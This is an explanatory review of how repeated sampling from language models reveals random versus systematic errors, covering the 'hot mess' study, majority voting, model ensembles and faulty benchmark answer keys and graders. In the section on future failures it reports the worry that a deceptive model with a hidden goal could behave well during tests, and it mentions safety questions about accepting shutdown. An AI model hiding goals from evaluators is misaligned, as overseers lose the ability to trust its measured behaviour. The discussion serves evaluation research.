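The study grew out of a blog post by one of its authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue a single goal, and pointed out that humans are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. For the post, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent.

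Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. They also worked on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check the finished code. For these tasks, the researchers split the error into random and systematic parts by treating each test as passed or failed.

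Each model answered each question at least 30 times. In a check that sampled o3-mini 100 times per question, the averages over all questions settled at around 30 samples, but the values for individual questions may not have.

On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers drew the 30 samples from ten prompts with different example questions, three samples from each. (Llama 3 and Gemma 3, two other open families, got no examples on GPQA.) The "random" part of the error therefore includes the effect of the examples. If a model always answered a question correctly with five of the prompts and always gave the same wrong answer with the other five, its error-incoherence would be 50% under the squared-error version, even though repeating any one prompt would never change the answer. An evaluator could separate the two effects by comparing samples from the same prompt with samples from different ones. On the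 programming tasks and safety questions, the researchers repeated the same request, so the examples can't explain the results there.

### Longer reasoning and more scatter

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average. The random share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning, for every model and on every type of task. On the programming tasks, it also rose with the number of actions the model took. The researchers call this pattern their most robust finding.

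Models were also less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Harder questions don't automatically make errors more random, though. On a question with one wrong answer, the squared-error version of error-incoherence equals p, the probability that the model answers correctly, so it falls as the question gets harder. For the random share to rise, more of the errors have to come from questions where the model's answers vary between samples, rather than from questions where it is consistently wrong.

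The researchers split each question's samples at the median length to compare long and short reasoning on the same question. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The programming tasks showed a similar difference between runs with many actions and runs with few.

This comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter. The same random draws affect both a sample's length and its answer, so a model that happens to start with a confusing line of reasoning may write more and also give an unusual answer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the questions could be responsible. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one can support several.

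In the same study, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This also makes it unlikely that longer reasoning simply causes incoherence. An evaluator can still use the correlation between the two. If one sample is much longer than usual for its question, its answer is probably less repeatable, so a few more samples are worth taking.

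In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared answers given with reasoning switched on and off. Wrong answers agreed with each other more often when reasoning was on, which is consistent with the concentrated errors that Shen and Yao saw in reasoning models.

### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then ran Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had less bias, and bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance also fell with size, quickly on the questions with short reasoning but slowly on those with long reasoning. As a result, error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest ones. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest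 group. The researchers describe the overall relationship between size and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

A rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model's answers have become more erratic. Suppose a larger model raises p from 0.95 to 0.97 on the 950 easier questions in the example and from 0.2 to 0.6 on the other 50. The totals over all the questions are:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
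|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 69 | 18 |
| Variance | 106 | 79 |
| Error-incoherence | 61% | 82% |

The larger model makes fewer mistakes and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is higher because the bias fell faster than the variance.

Graham and colleagues found the same divergence in the original study's data. For the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they calculated four other measures:

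- the entropy of each question's answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model fails a question that it usually gets right

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, including the two in which error-incoherence rose. The same happened on GPQA. Larger models gave more consistent answers to hard questions, even though a larger share of their remaining error was random.

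Graham and colleagues argue that the ratio climbs toward 1 as accuracy improves, and that this alone could produce the reported trend. That is possible, but higher accuracy doesn't always raise the ratio. If the larger model in the example got all 950 easier questions right every time and stayed at p = 0.2 on the other 50, error-incoherence would drop from 61% to 20%. Whether it rises or falls depends on which errors disappear first. It fell on the easy MMLU questions. A rise on hard questions is fairly good news for an evaluator, because repeated sampling can remove a larger share of the remaining errors.

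In the same study, the researchers also trained tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Here too, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. But these models ran at temperature 0 from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance came from the starting points, and the experiment provides no evidence about how much a model's answers to one question vary.

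### Averaging up to 32 samples

The most direct evidence that pooling samples removes only the random part of the error comes from a test with 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question. Each sample gave a probability for every option. Hägele and colleagues averaged these probabilities within ensembles of E samples and applied the decomposition as if each ensemble were a single answer. They compared ten non-overlapping ensembles of the same size at a time, so E could go up to 32.

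Averaging E independent answers should divide the variance by E and leave the bias unchanged. Both predictions held in the squared-error version, so error-incoherence dropped. In the logarithmic version, the bias also fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to the tiny number added to each probability.

Applied to the two example questions, the formula gives these squared errors:

| Samples averaged | Pen question | Date question |
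|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.005 | 1.14 |

Averaging 32 samples removes 92% of the error on the pen question but only 28% on the date question. The 1/E rate follows from the samples being independent, so the test could have failed only if the samples had depended on each other or the software had combined them wrongly. The size of the remaining error depends on the model and has to be measured.

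Voting changes the bias as well as the variance because it keeps only the most common answer, whereas averaging probabilities changes only the variance. On the pen question, voting reduces the squared error to 0, compared with 0.005 for averaging. On the date question, it raises the error from 1.60 toward 2, the value for an answer that is always wrong. Voting also converges faster, at an exponential rate instead of 1/E.

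An evaluator who picks the option with the highest average probability can get a different answer than a vote among the samples would give. Suppose two samples give option A 51% and option B 49%, and a third gives A 10% and B 90%. A wins the vote two to one, but B has the higher average probability, at 63%. Averaging gives more weight to confident samples, which helps only if the model is more likely to be right when it is more confident.

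Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce the random share too. They note that ensembles are often impractical when an AI system acts in the real world, because the system can't undo an action and try again.

### From benchmark errors to future failures

According to the study's blog post, the results are evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to have. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the measurements don't support this conclusion.

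RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure the amount of harm. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but this doesn't show that it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argues that a lack of ability can cause bias. A small model that always gets a physics question wrong isn't pursuing a wrong goal, so how fast its bias shrinks is poor evidence about goals. A third objection is that the original version of the study called its ratio "incoherence", which readers will take in its everyday sense.

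One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team revised the blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". A longer reply below the post defends the paper on the grounds that trends measured on small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, so trends in the types of error should predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. According to the reply, a model that secretly pursues its own goal would also show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted.

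That last point assumes that the hidden goal affects the measured answers. RobertM worries that a deceptive model would behave well during the tests, in which case its remaining errors could be entirely random.

The paper's results are also weak evidence about how a superintelligent system would fail, for a reason that doesn't depend on deception. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals for the tasks they measured were close to the intended ones. They expect bias to dominate if developers train a capable model toward the wrong goal, because the model would then learn that goal well. Their results are thus mainly about how models fail at tasks they were trained to do correctly.

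More recent models usually give compatible answers when asked the same simple question repeatedly. Graham and colleagues asked 16 commercial models, including Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions on topics such as drunk driving and keeping the cash from a lost wallet, 20 times each. Another language model judged all 20 answers compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model tested. But the tested models had reasoning off or set to low effort, so the experiment didn't test the long reasoning on which Hägele and colleagues found the most random errors.

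## Checking whether a model's wrong answers agree with each other

When a model answers a question correctly in six of 16 samples, the correct answer wins a vote among the samples if the ten wrong answers are split evenly among five alternatives, but loses if they are all the same. The success rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to keep the answers as well as the grades to tell them apart.

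### Calculating the concentration

This table shows the wrong-answer concentration, the most common wrong answer's share of all wrong samples, for three four-option questions with 20 samples each, where A is correct:

| | A | B | C | D | Concentration | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 | right |
| Question 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | wrong |
| Question 3 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12/12 = 1 | wrong |

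An even spread over the wrong options gives a concentration of 1/3 on a question with four options and 1/9 on one with ten. But random guesses rarely spread evenly. If 12 wrong samples fall at random on three wrong options, the average concentration is 0.48. A single wrong sample always has a concentration of 1. An evaluator should therefore compare the measured concentration with the average that random guessing would give for the same number of wrong samples.

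Althoubi avoids this problem with a different measure, the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong samples drawn from the same question agree. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, then

collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The three questions score 0.27, 0.56 and 1. Random guessing among three wrong options gives an average score of 1/3 for any number of wrong samples, as long as there are at least two. The evaluator still needs the concentration to predict the result of a vote, because the correct answer has to get more votes than the most common wrong one.

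Both measures depend on how the software reads the answers. If it treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, errors look more scattered than they are. One of Althoubi's models seemed to give 20 different answers on a four-option benchmark until Althoubi removed the responses that matched none of the options.

### Questions that the vote gets wrong

Shen and Yao drew 20 samples per question from several models on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. They calculated the concentration for the questions on which the majority vote was wrong. The concentration was higher than expected from uniform guessing for every model on both benchmarks. On many of these questions, every wrong sample gave the same answer.

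Looking only at questions where a wrong answer won the vote makes the wrong samples somewhat more concentrated, since an answer has to be common to win. That can't explain the cases where all the wrong samples agree. If only one wrong answer appears among 20 samples and it wins the vote, it must have at least ten of them. If ten wrong samples fell at random on three wrong options, all ten would land on the same one about once in 20,000 times.

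Concentration was higher in larger models and in reasoning-oriented ones. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. Althoubi's experiment tests this more directly because it used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. The collision index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500.

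The models also got fewer problems wrong with reasoning, and those problems were harder, which could have affected the result. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the questions on which a model's greedy answer and 15 random samples were all the same wrong answer. As the Qwen and Llama models got larger, the number of these questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the number of other errors fell sharply. A larger model may therefore have a higher concentration without making more repeated mistakes, because it makes fewer scattered ones. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes samples agree more often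 than they would at 1.

Voting doesn't necessarily become less useful overall when wrong answers agree more often. In Althoubi's data, turning reasoning on reduced the share of problems with at most three correct samples out of eight from 37% to 14% on average. Voting corrects a smaller share of these problems if their wrong answers agree, but the drop leaves fewer of them to correct. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models.

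### First answers that survive the reasoning

A repeated error may already be present before the model starts to reason. Shen and Yao asked two models to answer directly, without reasoning, and then to solve the same questions with full reasoning. They counted how often an initially wrong answer came back unchanged:

| Model and benchmark | Wrong without reasoning | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning |
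|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, DetectBench | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSR | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, DetectBench | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MuSR | 38% | 59% |

How often a model's wrong answers agree varies between benchmarks partly because the number of options varies. A random guess repeats a given wrong answer one time in three on a question with three options, like some of those in MuSR, and one time in ten on a question with ten options.

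Reasoning changed most of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, but about half of the errors that remained were answers it had already given without reasoning. The model got 183 of the 350 questions wrong without reasoning and 100 wrong with full reasoning, and it gave the same wrong answer both times on 48 of them. On MuSR, about two thirds of the final errors were repeated answers.

A false belief or a misleading question could produce the same mistake both times, so the agreement doesn't prove that the first answer influenced the second. An evaluator could investigate the cause by checking whether two separate reasoned answers agree more often than a direct answer and a reasoned one do.

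Asking the model to choose between its own answers doesn't solve the problem either. Shen and Yao recorded an answer partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning, when the model was already confident, and compared it with the final answer. When the two differed, they asked the model to pick one, without telling it which came first. It picked the later answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was correct, it picked that answer 7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

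### Repeated errors in mathematics and code

Developers who train models by trial and error also want to know how often wrong answers repeat, since a repeated failure teaches the model little. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, drew 24 independent samples per problem from two small models. These are the shares of wrong samples that repeated an earlier one:

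| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46% | 47% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62% | 41% |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 77% | 78% |

A repeat here is a wrong sample that matches any earlier wrong sample for the same problem, so the repeat rate differs from concentration. If 20 wrong samples consist of ten answers given twice each, the repeat rate is 50% but the concentration is 10%. The repeat rate also tends to rise as more samples are drawn, and it counts wrong samples from problems the model usually solves. The figure of almost half on MATH-500 therefore doesn't mean that half the wrong samples gave the most common wrong answer.

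For mathematics, two samples match if their final answers are the same. For code, they match if the automatic tests return exactly the same text. On LiveCodeBench, that text includes the program's wrong output, so a match is fairly strong evidence that two programs share an error. On MBPP+, the text lists which of three tests failed and the error each one raised. An ordinary failed test in Python doesn't report what the program returned, so two programs with different wrong results can still match. This probably accounts for part of the high repeat rate on MBPP+.

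The researchers also gave the models their previous answers. On MATH-500, when Qwen3-8B was given its last wrong answer and told that it was incorrect, it repeated that answer 61% of the time. Only 17% of independent samples for the same problems gave that answer. Asking a model to revise its answer therefore can't replace drawing a new sample, even when the model is told that the answer is wrong.

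### Why longer reasoning can also look more random

Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher concentration in reasoning models, because the two results use different measures. Concentration compares wrong samples with each other, and Shen and Yao calculated it only for questions that the vote got wrong. Error-incoherence, the random share of a model's total error, covers all questions and also rises when a model sometimes gives the correct answer.

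Both measures can therefore go up at once. Take a four-option question on which the success rate rises from 10% to 45% while the wrong answers become concentrated:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10% | 45% |
| Wrong options | 30%, 30%, 30% | 55%, 0%, 0% |
| Concentration | 0.33 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Voting picks a wrong answer in both cases. Afterwards, the wrong samples all agree, but a larger share of the error is random because the model switches between one wrong answer and the right one.

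The experiments also varied reasoning in different ways. Althoubi switched it on or off, while Hägele and colleagues compared questions and samples with longer and shorter reasoning. Turning reasoning on could make errors agree more often, even if unusually long reasoning makes them scatter again. Calculating the collision index separately for the longer and shorter samples on each question would test this directly.

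### Why more samples from one model don't help

When a question's truth margin is negative, drawing more samples from the same model only makes the wrong answer more certain to win the vote. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports how consistently the same wrong answer wins on tasks where a model must plan a series of steps with software tools. On 24 of the 25 tasks where the vote among Qwen3.5-9B's samples chose a wrong plan, the same plan won again in a separate run.

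Changing how a model searches for a plan sometimes helps. With a branching search, Qwen3.5-9B chose the same wrong plan as it had with the original method on 14 of the 15 tasks where both methods failed. For GPT-4o-mini, the two methods produced the same wrong plan on only 5 of 22 tasks.

Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help much either. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing so on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the correct answer was missing from all 16 samples in 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so no method of choosing among those samples could have found it.

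### Asking different models

Adding other models can change the margin, because the vote then depends on the average of all the models' answer shares. In the leap-year example, one model gives the correct answer in 20% of samples and "five" in 70%. Suppose two other models each give the correct answer 60% of the time and "five" 20% of the time. With one vote from each model, the correct answer has an average share of 47% and "five" has 37%, so the margin becomes positive.

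Shen and Yao tested this on questions where Qwen3-8B changed its answer partway through its reasoning. They asked three other models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini) to solve each question without seeing Qwen's answers, and combined their results by voting. For comparison, they repeated the test with three new samples from Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Questions | Correct with three other models | Correct with three Qwen3-8B samples |
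|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 43 | 24 | 22 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26 | 14 | 5 |
| MuSiQue | 106 | 58 | 26 |

The questions in the last two benchmarks require facts from several texts. The other models did much better on those two and slightly better on MuSR. Adding two more models, for a total of five, didn't raise the number of correct answers on any of the three benchmarks where Shen and Yao tried it.

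This test doesn't show that mixing models helps in itself. At least one of the three models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, is far larger than Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model can make the vote more accurate just by being right more often. The test also used questions on which Qwen3-8B had been unstable, which puts new Qwen samples at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use different models with about the same accuracy.

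Over seven benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.5% to 75.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 70.8% to 73.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B's reported gain was 8.6 points, but at most 2 of those could have come from consulting other models, because the method did so on only 4 of 198 questions. The method also never consults other models when Qwen is wrong in the same way throughout its reasoning, so an evaluator looking for systematic failures should send those questions to other models too.

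The other models should solve the question themselves. When Shen and Yao instead showed them Qwen's two full solutions and asked which was right, the models chose the later one more than 90% of the time, much as Qwen had.

How often different models share an error varies widely. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The format probably contributes to the difference between the two studies' rates of shared error, since Tan and colleagues looked at written answers,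 which can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers.

Choosing models from different developers somewhat reduces the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agree more often when both are wrong, but that more accurate models also share more errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied true-or-false claims, where two wrong verdicts always agree. Using verdicts read from the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

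Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence. If each accepts 20% of false claims, they will both accept the same 4% even when their errors are unrelated. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better check than one from a different family.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems that all 67 tested models got wrong. Voting among the models' answers could not solve these problems. An evaluator should check whether the answer key is wrong before counting them as failures.

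## Telling a model's failure from a faulty question, prompt or grader

When the same wrong answer remains the most common one across repeated samples, something that stays the same between samples must be causing it. The cause may be the model, but the answer key, the grading software, the wording of the question and the order of its options also stay the same. More samples can't separate these causes, so an evaluator has to change or inspect them one at a time.

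The table lists six checks. The first two are at the top because they often identify the cause of a failure from answers the evaluator already has, and because a wrong answer key makes the other checks pointless. Reading the model's reasoning is last because it takes the most time.

| Check | The model fails on the problem itself if | Something else is the likely cause if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve the question without looking at the answer key | the key has the only right answer | the key is wrong, or several answers are defensible |
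| 2. Look at the rejected answers | they are complete and wrong | the grader rejects correct answers, or the answers break off |
| 3. Reword the question | the same wrong answer comes back | the failure disappears |
| 4. Reorder the options | the model keeps choosing the same content | the model keeps choosing the same letter |
| 5. Ask other models | they give the correct answer | they all give the same "wrong" answer |
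| 6. Read the reasoning | the samples share a faulty step | the steps are sound, but rest on another reading of the question |

### Wrong answer keys

Faulty questions can account for a large part of a model's failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined parts of 15 older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as faulty and corrected the answer to one more. One faulty question mentions ten cow stalls at first and twenty later.

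The models made 10.1 errors on average on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 that remained, so flaws in the benchmark caused about half of the errors. On SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems, such flaws caused 77% of the errors. But they caused only 5% on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, so evaluators can't assume that the errors models still make on an old benchmark come from its flaws.

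These figures also imply that an average model "failed" only about five of the 27 bad GSM8K questions and matched the answer key on the other 22 or so. Checking only the failed questions removes the bad ones from a list of failures, but the score will still include successes on questions that have no clear answer.

Repeated samples can help an evaluator decide which questions to check first. Vendrow and colleagues expected capable models to disagree with the answer key when the key is wrong, and with each other when the question is badly written. Similarly, nearly all samples from one model may agree on a different answer when the key is wrong, and they may split between two readings when the question is ambiguous. But a misconception also produces a unanimous wrong answer, so someone still has to solve the question.

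Experts also make mistakes when they write questions. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Before the update, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that, over 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. A problem with a wrong answer key would have stayed unsolved however often the model ran, so errors in the benchmark may have lowered that limit.

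### Graders that reject correct work

On programming benchmarks, the tests that grade the code can be wrong even when the task is reasonable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

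They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

One task, for example, asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of program code. The task's tests import a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

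The 64 runs showed which tasks were worth auditing, but they couldn't separate the 82 faulty tasks from the other 56. The audit shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The full rate could be higher, because the engineers looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with.

An occasional success doesn't prove that the tests are fair, since a model may guess a name that the tests require or remember it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that parameter and the software version that introduced it.

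OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers formed an opinion of each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis or the model's attempt, which kept a plausible attempt from swaying them.

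Some of the broken tasks have weak tests, so incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is below 30% partly because a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

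### Answers that break off

Some samples count as wrong because they contain no readable answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tested reasoning models on ARC, a set of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers limited each answer, including its reasoning, to 65,536 tokens. These are the results for 4,160 answers by GPT-OSS-120B at each level of reasoning effort:

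| Reasoning effort | Wrong answers | Wrong answers without a valid grid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,119 | 60 (2%) |
| Medium | 2,040 | 38 (2%) |
| High | 1,153 | 411 (36%) |

At high effort, more than a third of the failed answers were either unfinished or had no grid that the software could read. The model scored 72.3%, and would have scored 82.2% if all 411 of these answers had been correct. The true effect on the score is probably smaller, because a model is likely to run out of space more often on puzzles it can't solve.

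Missing answers can also distort a vote. If a model hits the limit in 60% of samples and answers correctly in the other 40%, the most common result is "no answer". The evaluator should count the unfinished samples separately and draw new ones with a higher limit. Other restrictions can have the same effect, such as FrontierMath's requirement that a model submit its answer as a short program that finishes within 30 seconds.

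### Rewording the question

If the answer key and the grader are sound, the evaluator can reword the question without changing the answer or the steps needed to reach it. In the sugar-and-water problem, for instance, giving both ingredients in teaspoons would test whether the mixed units caused Qwen's mistake.

Each wording needs enough samples for a fair comparison. If all 16 samples fail with the old wording, at least five of 16 must be correct with the new one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test. An evaluator who picks the best of ten new wordings should confirm the result with fresh samples.

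If a model gives the same wrong answer to several wordings of a question, the wording probably isn't the cause. If rewording the question removes the failure, either the original was unclear or the model misread a phrase that people would understand. Having a few people answer the original question would help show which.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports failures that persisted when the prompt changed. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they tested. On several GPQA questions, every participant who tested them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples.

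On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant had at least 80% of their GPT-4.1 samples agree on a wrong answer. On 50%, at least one participant did. The gap suggests that the prompt mattered on some questions, though participants may also have reached different versions of the model, since nobody recorded which version answered. "Every participant" often means only a few people, because on average two or three people tested the same question with the same model and type of prompt.

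A few of these questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key. The failures on the others persisted when the prompt changed, but the options stayed in the same order, so option order could still explain them.

### Reordering the options

Ding took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time regardless of its content, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order.

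The smaller model's accuracy dropped from 50% in the original order to 29% in random orders, and the larger model's from 46% to 39%. With only 48 questions, these drops could be due to chance. Neither model was a reasoning model, and reasoning models may depend less on the order.

A model's preference for one letter can look the same as a firm misconception. Suppose a model answers C in 91% of samples and each of the other three letters in 3%, whatever the options are. When the correct answer is B, the model is right 3% of the time, and nearly all its wrong samples agree. When the correct answer is moved to C, the model is right 91% of the time. Averaged over all four positions, its accuracy is 25%, the same as blind guessing. A model with a firm misconception would instead choose the same wrong option wherever it appeared, and would be right 3% of the time in every position.

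Real models can come close to the first case. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions, moving the options so that each question's correct answer appeared once at each letter. In the original order, the very small Llama-3.2-1B answered A 81% of the time. It was accurate when the correct answer was at A and did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was at any other letter.

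Ali counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. If a model guesses with fixed letter preferences, its chance of passing is the product of its four letter probabilities. Since these add up to 1, the product is at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

However, the rule also penalizes random errors. A model with p = 0.95 in every position gets all four single samples right only 81% of the time. An evaluator who draws several samples per position can apply the rule to the four majority votes instead.

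Ding's results show that 50 samples of one prompt reveal little about the cause of a failure. Every sample has the same wording and layout, so even if all 50 give the same wrong answer, the evaluator can't tell whether the model failed on the problem itself or on how it was presented. To find out, the evaluator has to change the prompt and sample again.

### Asking another model

If another model reliably gives the correct answer, the question can be answered and the answer key is probably right. This is weaker evidence if the other model may have seen the solution in training, as GPT-5.2 had for some of the programming tasks.

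If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the evaluator should go back to the first check. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and all four models got the same six wrong. On one of the six, the keyed answer is B but every model answered D, so the key may well be wrong.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may still be right, because models share mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. If their wrong choices had been unrelated, they would have matched on about five. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, or they may tend to choose the same option letters. Giving each model the options in several orders would show whether the letters matter.

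### Failures that appear to share a cause

After removing the faulty questions, an evaluator may look for a common cause behind the remaining failures, such as a fact that the model lacks. Questions that tend to fail in the same runs may share such a cause, but Ali's experiments show that the evaluation software can also create this pattern.

In these experiments, a run is one answer to every question. The model doesn't change between runs, so each question's success rate stays the same. A missing fact can lower the success rates of two questions, but it can't make both fail in run 7 and both succeed in run 8. Only something the questions share within a run can do that.

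To look for such links, Ali calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across runs, then computed the eigenvalues of the resulting table. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows a single pattern, with some questions rising and falling together. If the questions are independent, all the eigenvalues would be 1 with unlimited runs. With a limited number of runs, chance pushes the largest one up to about

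(1 + √(number of questions / number of runs))²

For 173 questions and 100 runs, this limit is 5.36. A clearly larger eigenvalue means that the model gets some questions right or wrong in the same runs more often than chance would produce.

In 12 experiments where each answer had its own random seed, no eigenvalue exceeded the limit. In three other experiments, two to four eigenvalues exceeded it. In one of these, all the questions in a run shared a seed, and in the other two they shared a set of worked examples that changed from run to run.

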